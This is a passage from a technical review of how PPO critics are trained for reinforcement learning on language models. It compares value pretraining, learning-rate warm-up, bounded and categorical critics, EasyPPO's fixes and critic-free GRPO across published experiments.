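The learning-rate schedule also gave the critic a head start. Each model's learning rate rose gradually over its first 50 updates. The critic made 12 updates per step and reached its full rate in about four steps, while the policy made one update per step and took 50. By step 50 the critic had made 600 updates on about 410,000 answers, possibly as many as VAPO's value pretraining used. The policy was also changing during those 50 steps, at about half its full rate on average, so the schedule separated the two models' training much less than holding the policy fixed would have. Hu and colleagues report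 no run without the gradual increase, so its contribution is unknown.

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, also set λ = 1 and skip value pretraining. They argue that the usual critic, which is as large as the policy, needs a lot of compute and often predicts badly when a long answer receives a single reward at the end. In their first tests, a critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved an 8-billion-parameter policy "even without critic warm-up", though by less than a full-sized critic did.

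Liu and colleagues' remedy is to average the predictions of two small critics. If the two critics' errors have equal variance and correlation k, averaging leaves (1 + k)/2 of that variance, which is half if the errors are uncorrelated and all of it if they are identical. Two copies of one language model trained on the same answers behaved almost identically, so averaging them helped little. The method therefore splits the answers to each prompt between the critics, so that both see every prompt but learn from different answers.

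Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could guide a 14-billion-parameter policy, though one alone could not. The full method beat ordinary PPO by more than 6 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3 per cent with larger ones. It also ignores the 20 per cent of tokens on which the critics agree most. That step alone added about six points in one test, so more accurate values may explain only part of the gain.

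The settings again favour the critics early on. Their learning rate is ten times the policy's, and they reach it after 5 updates, compared with 50 for the policy. Zheng and colleagues had recommended critic pretraining instead of a gradual increase in the learning rate, but these two recipes suggest that the gradual increase, combined with a fast critic, can sometimes replace pretraining.

### Keeping predictions in range

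Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for causes of instability one at a time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. With so few problems, a sound recipe should solve almost all of them, so failure suggests a fault in the optimisation. Each run lasted 1,500 rounds of 1,024 answers. Warming up the critic did not help in this setting, so they updated both the policy and the critic from the first round.

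In Qi and colleagues' runs, PPO collapsed even at λ = 1 because its clipping rule limits the relative change in a token's probability. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping takes effect, but a token with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. Training became stable when they limited the absolute change instead. A better critic could not have fixed this problem. Open-Reasoner-Zero avoids it by making one policy update per batch, whereas these runs made four.

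When they lowered λ to 0.99, training became unstable again, because the critic's errors now biased the policy updates. Some predictions lay far outside the range of the rewards, which were 0 or 1. They therefore passed the critic's raw output z through a function that cannot leave that range:

V = 1/2 + arctan(z) / π

The training reward then approached 1. This function turns a raw output of −4 into 0.08 and an output of 4 into 0.92, so even a critic with a reward model's scale would start within range. Yuan and colleagues saw "range alignment" as the first phase of value pretraining, and the bounded output achieves much of it without training. The bound also limits how bad the critic's initial predictions can be. If half the answers are correct, explained variance cannot fall below −3, compared with the −33.6 seen in *T1*.

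Bounding requires a known reward range, and a rule that checks answers provides one. A reward model's score has no fixed limits, and RLHF adds a KL penalty to it, so developers would have to clip the total first.

The critic's training targets caused a further problem. At λ = 0.99, explained variance against these targets quickly approached 1 while policy training remained unstable. The targets included the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic could match them without predicting rewards well. Training the critic on observed returns instead made the policy improve faster and more steadily. The recipe was then stable with a policy λ below 1 and no critic warm-up. This is stronger evidence against the need for value pretraining than success at λ = 1. However, the problems were easy for the model, and an untrained critic's weaknesses might show more on harder ones.

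In their larger experiments, Qi and colleagues did warm up every critic, for 15 rounds. Their baseline combined this warm-up with observed-return targets and length-adaptive λ, the main changes that VC-PPO and VAPO make to the critic and the advantages. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, the baseline's accuracy on AIME 2025 stopped improving after 100 steps. Bounding the critic's predictions and not normalising the advantages gave substantially higher accuracy. The resulting method also beat a group-average baseline on this model, using the same number of answers, and roughly matched it on the model's base version.

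*Start Classifying* (2026) also bounds the critic's predictions, by replacing its single output with probabilities for 101 possible values. The prediction is the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities. The critic trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, on a target that spreads smoothly over the values nearest the return. PPO still receives one number per token, so the policy update does not change.

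Every critic in the comparison had value pretraining, and λ was 1. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on five sets of competition problems was 15.9 for ordinary PPO, 16.0 for DAPO and 18.7 for the categorical critic. A critic that only classified answers as right or wrong scored 15.5, so classification alone does not explain the gain.

The paper attributes part of the improvement to better calibration. On the 2024 AIME questions, the ordinary critic gave wrong answers an average advantage of −0.60 and correct ones +0.23. An accurate critic can produce a similar imbalance. If 72 per cent of answers were correct and it predicted 0.72 for each, the advantages would be −0.72 and +0.28, nearly the same ratio. But the policy was right in 34 per cent of attempts and solved 63 per cent of the problems at least once, so its success rate on the problems it could solve was roughly 54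 per cent. At that rate, the average advantage is about −0.15 rather than zero, so the critic's predictions were about 0.15 too high. The imbalance grew between steps 30 and 300, so value pretraining had not prevented it.

### Faults that grow during training

*EasyPPO* gives the strongest evidence that a warm-up is not enough. All five methods in its main comparison trained the critic alone for 30 steps, on at least 15,360 answers, before updating the policy. Each of the four baselines still collapsed on at least one of three tasks. The table gives the best validation scores on FrontierCS (open-ended programming with graded scores), the 2024 AIME questions and Search-R1 (answering questions with a search tool). HL-Gauss PPO is the method from *Start Classifying*.

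| Method | FrontierCS | AIME | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| PPO, overlong answers filtered | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.4 | 63.1 | 42.3 |
| VAPO, without its imitation loss | 5.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
| EasyPPO | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

EasyPPO's 1.5-point lead on AIME is within sampling error, so the main evidence for it is that its runs did not collapse. On FrontierCS, the researchers repeated the training with three different critic initialisations. None of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the three runs with filtering alone did. If the methods were equally prone to collapse and two of the six runs collapsed, both would be runs with filtering alone one time in five, so this result is suggestive at best.

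One fault comes from leaving answers that reach the length limit out of training. Developers often do this because the rewards for these answers are a poor guide to the quality of the unfinished reasoning. Suppose 40 per cent of answers reach the limit and score 0, and the rest average 0.5. A critic that learns only from completed answers predicts 0.5, so completed answers have an average advantage of zero and training doesn't push the policy to finish more often. In a FrontierCS run with such a critic, nearly every answer eventually hit the limit. EasyPPO leaves overlong answers out of the policy's updates but keeps them in the critic's. The critic then predicts 0.3, and completed answers get an average advantage of +0.2.

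Another fault is that prompts with unpredictable returns dominate the critic's updates. For a given prompt, the expected squared size of the critic's gradient is proportional to

(prediction error)² + variance of the returns

If two prompts' returns have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.3, and the critic is off by 0.1 on both, the noisier prompt contributes 8 times as much to the critic's loss. The ratio rises to about 35 when the error falls to 0.01. The imbalance therefore gets worse as the critic improves, and value pretraining would make this happen sooner. EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its returns, which it estimates from 16 or 32 answers. It also splits each batch into four critic updates and clips each update's gradient separately, so that an outlier affects fewer answers.

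Reward-model scores vary continuously, like FrontierCS scores, so this fault could matter in RLHF. But the fix needs several answers per prompt, and not needing them is one of a critic's main advantages over group averages.

Qi and colleagues identify a problem with the policy's updates late in training. Many PPO implementations divide the advantages by their standard deviation in the batch. Suppose the policy answers 98 per cent of problems correctly and the critic predicts 0.98 each time. Correct answers then get an advantage of +0.02 and wrong ones −0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Division turns these into +0.14 and −7. The updates therefore stay as large as before, even though the policy has almost nothing left to learn. In the small test, using the raw advantages reached a similar training reward and reduced overfitting. On the larger dataset, it helped only modestly.

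Some critics also respond too little to what happens within an answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls this value flattening. On reasoning problems, the true chance of success often changed sharply from one point to the next while the critic's prediction barely changed. In FrozenLake, predictions became smoother across the grid as the maze grew. Li and colleagues' critic, which mostly predicted a problem's difficulty for the first thousand tokens, may have had the same fault. Ordinary value pretraining uses the same targets at every token as PPO with λ = 1, so it seems unlikely to fix value flattening by itself.

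### When a critic repays its cost

Whether to stabilise the critic or drop it depends on what a sound critic adds. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The runs varied in the number of answers per policy update (B), the length and difficulty of the task, and how much PPO relied on its critic. Both methods used the same policy update rule but calculated advantages differently.

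Their theory measures how well an estimated policy gradient points in the true direction. A cosine of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On average it is about

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the agreement that unlimited samples would give and ν measures the noise. Bootstrapping from a critic lowers ν but can also lower c. Take c = 0.8 and ν = 100 for PPO, and c = 1 and ν = 400 for GRPO. With 16 answers, the cosines are 0.30 for PPO and 0.20 for GRPO. With 1,024, they are 0.76 and 0.85. The methods are equal at about 430 answers, and beyond that PPO's bias costs more than its lower noise saves.

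The results with language models follow this pattern. In the table, α sets PPO's length-adaptive λ, and a lower α means more reliance on the critic. The mathematics scores are averages over five benchmarks and three seeds. The terminal scores use one seed and are averages over two benchmarks in which an agent works at a command line.

| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
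|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In both settings, PPO led with small batches but lost its lead with large ones. When it relied heavily on the critic (α = 0.1), it fell two points behind GRPO at 1,024 answers.

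Wei and colleagues pretrained every language-model critic, so they measured the effect of using a pretrained critic but not how much of that effect came from pretraining. They left pretraining out of their compute estimates because all the PPO runs in a setting shared one pretrained critic. For the terminal agents, PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Pretraining the critic took about 50 more GPU-hours, so even a single PPO run with its own pretraining would have used less than half of GRPO's compute.

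In mathematics, the extra answers used for pretraining matter more at the smallest batch size. Pretraining used 3,200 answers, as many as the whole policy run used at 4 answers per update, so a fairer comparison is GRPO with about 8 answers per update. That would probably score near 42, halfway between GRPO's scores of 40.3 at 4 answers and 43.3 at 16. PPO's best variant would still score higher, but by about one point instead of nearly three.

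The critics for the simulated control tasks were not pretrained. Their output weights started at zero, with a fixed offset, so each initially predicted the same constant for every state. Before training, such a critic is no worse than a constant baseline, apart from any error in the offset. PPO outperformed GRPO at the smallest batch size in five of the six control settings. The result may not transfer to larger critics, since these were tiny networks, but it shows that a critic can be useful early in training without value pretraining if its initial predictions are harmless.

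More accurate values barely improved the final policy in mathematics. Showing the critic the reference answer and a solution raised its explained variance at the last token from 0.53 to 0.97, but validation accuracy stayed within 0.9 points of runs with an ordinary critic. Qi and colleagues found larger gains from showing the critic reference answers on a dataset of 40,300 problems, but on their small dataset the policy overfitted sooner.

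### Doing without a critic

Group-average baselines have no cold start because they are not learned. GRPO's baseline is the average reward of the current policy's answers to a prompt, so it is right on average from the first step and changes with the policy. It is also accurate enough for many purposes. With 16 answers to a prompt, comparing each answer's reward with the average of the other 15 gives only about 7 per cent more variance than comparing it with the prompt's true average.

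Because GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, a batch of 1,024 answers covers only 64 prompts in groups of 16, whereas PPO can use 1,024 different prompts. Groups in which every answer earns the same reward also give GRPO no training signal. If the policy solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, 44 per cent of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and at a 1 per cent success rate the figure is 85 per cent. One remedy is to sample replacements for these groups, which requires more answers. Another is to include average rewards from earlier answers to similar prompts in the baseline, so that the answers in a group of failures still score below it. Neither remedy needs a critic, but the earlier averages can become outdated, as a critic's predictions can.

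GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. When rewards vary continuously, two answers with almost equal scores can therefore receive advantages as large as those of a good answer and a bad one. In one of Wei and colleagues' control tasks, this division made GRPO perform worse than a version without it, and the same could happen with scores from a reward model.

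GRPO has a more basic weakness on long tasks, because a mistake in the last of 50 turns counts against the 49 good ones before it. In a simulated running task, its noise measure ν rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes lengthened from 5 actions to 200. The terminal agents took up to 64 turns, and GRPO trailed PPO by as much as 5.9 points until batches reached 2,048 answers. Yang and colleagues note that researchers sometimes argue for critics on long tasks, and these runs support that argument when answers are hard to generate in large numbers. The runs do not show that critic-free training is less stable, because the study compares scores and does not count collapses.

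### Overlap with value pretraining

Some of these fixes would leave value pretraining with less to do, while others address faults that it cannot reach.

| Fix | Fault | Could value pretraining correct it? | Critic's preparation in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 for the policy | The critic's errors bias the updates | Partly, by making early errors smaller | None in Open-Reasoner-Zero |
| Observed returns as critic targets | The critic learns from its own errors | Only before policy training starts | None in the small test, 15 rounds in larger ones |
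| Bounded predictions | Predictions outside the reward range | Yes, at the start | None in the small test, 15 rounds in larger ones |
| Categorical critic | Poorly calibrated predictions | Partly, but the fault appeared despite pretraining | Pretrained |
| Two small critics | Errors of a single small critic | Partly | None |
| Overlong answers kept for the critic | The critic learns the wrong average | No | 30 steps |
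| Critic loss scaled by return noise | Noisy prompts dominate critic updates | No | 30 steps |
| Raw advantages | Updates stay large near the optimum | No | None in the small test, 15 rounds in larger ones |
| Group averages | Any fault in the critic | Not applicable | No critic |

Bounded predictions overlap most with value pretraining, since both prevent the large errors a new critic can make. The two may also work well together, because pretraining cannot stop predictions from leaving the range later. *Start Classifying*, *EasyPPO* and the larger experiments by Qi and colleagues all combine their fixes with some critic preparation, but none reports scores for the same fix with and without that preparation. Qi and colleagues come closest with a remark that a warm-up did not help, but this was on a small set of problems that the model could already solve.

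Nearly all this evidence comes from experiments with verifiable rewards. In the experiment closest to human feedback, Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts, with another language model scoring each answer against a rubric. Their critic-based method learned faster than the group-average baseline, which eventually reached a similar reward. The ordinary critic ended with a slightly lower reward, even though it had the same 15-round warm-up.
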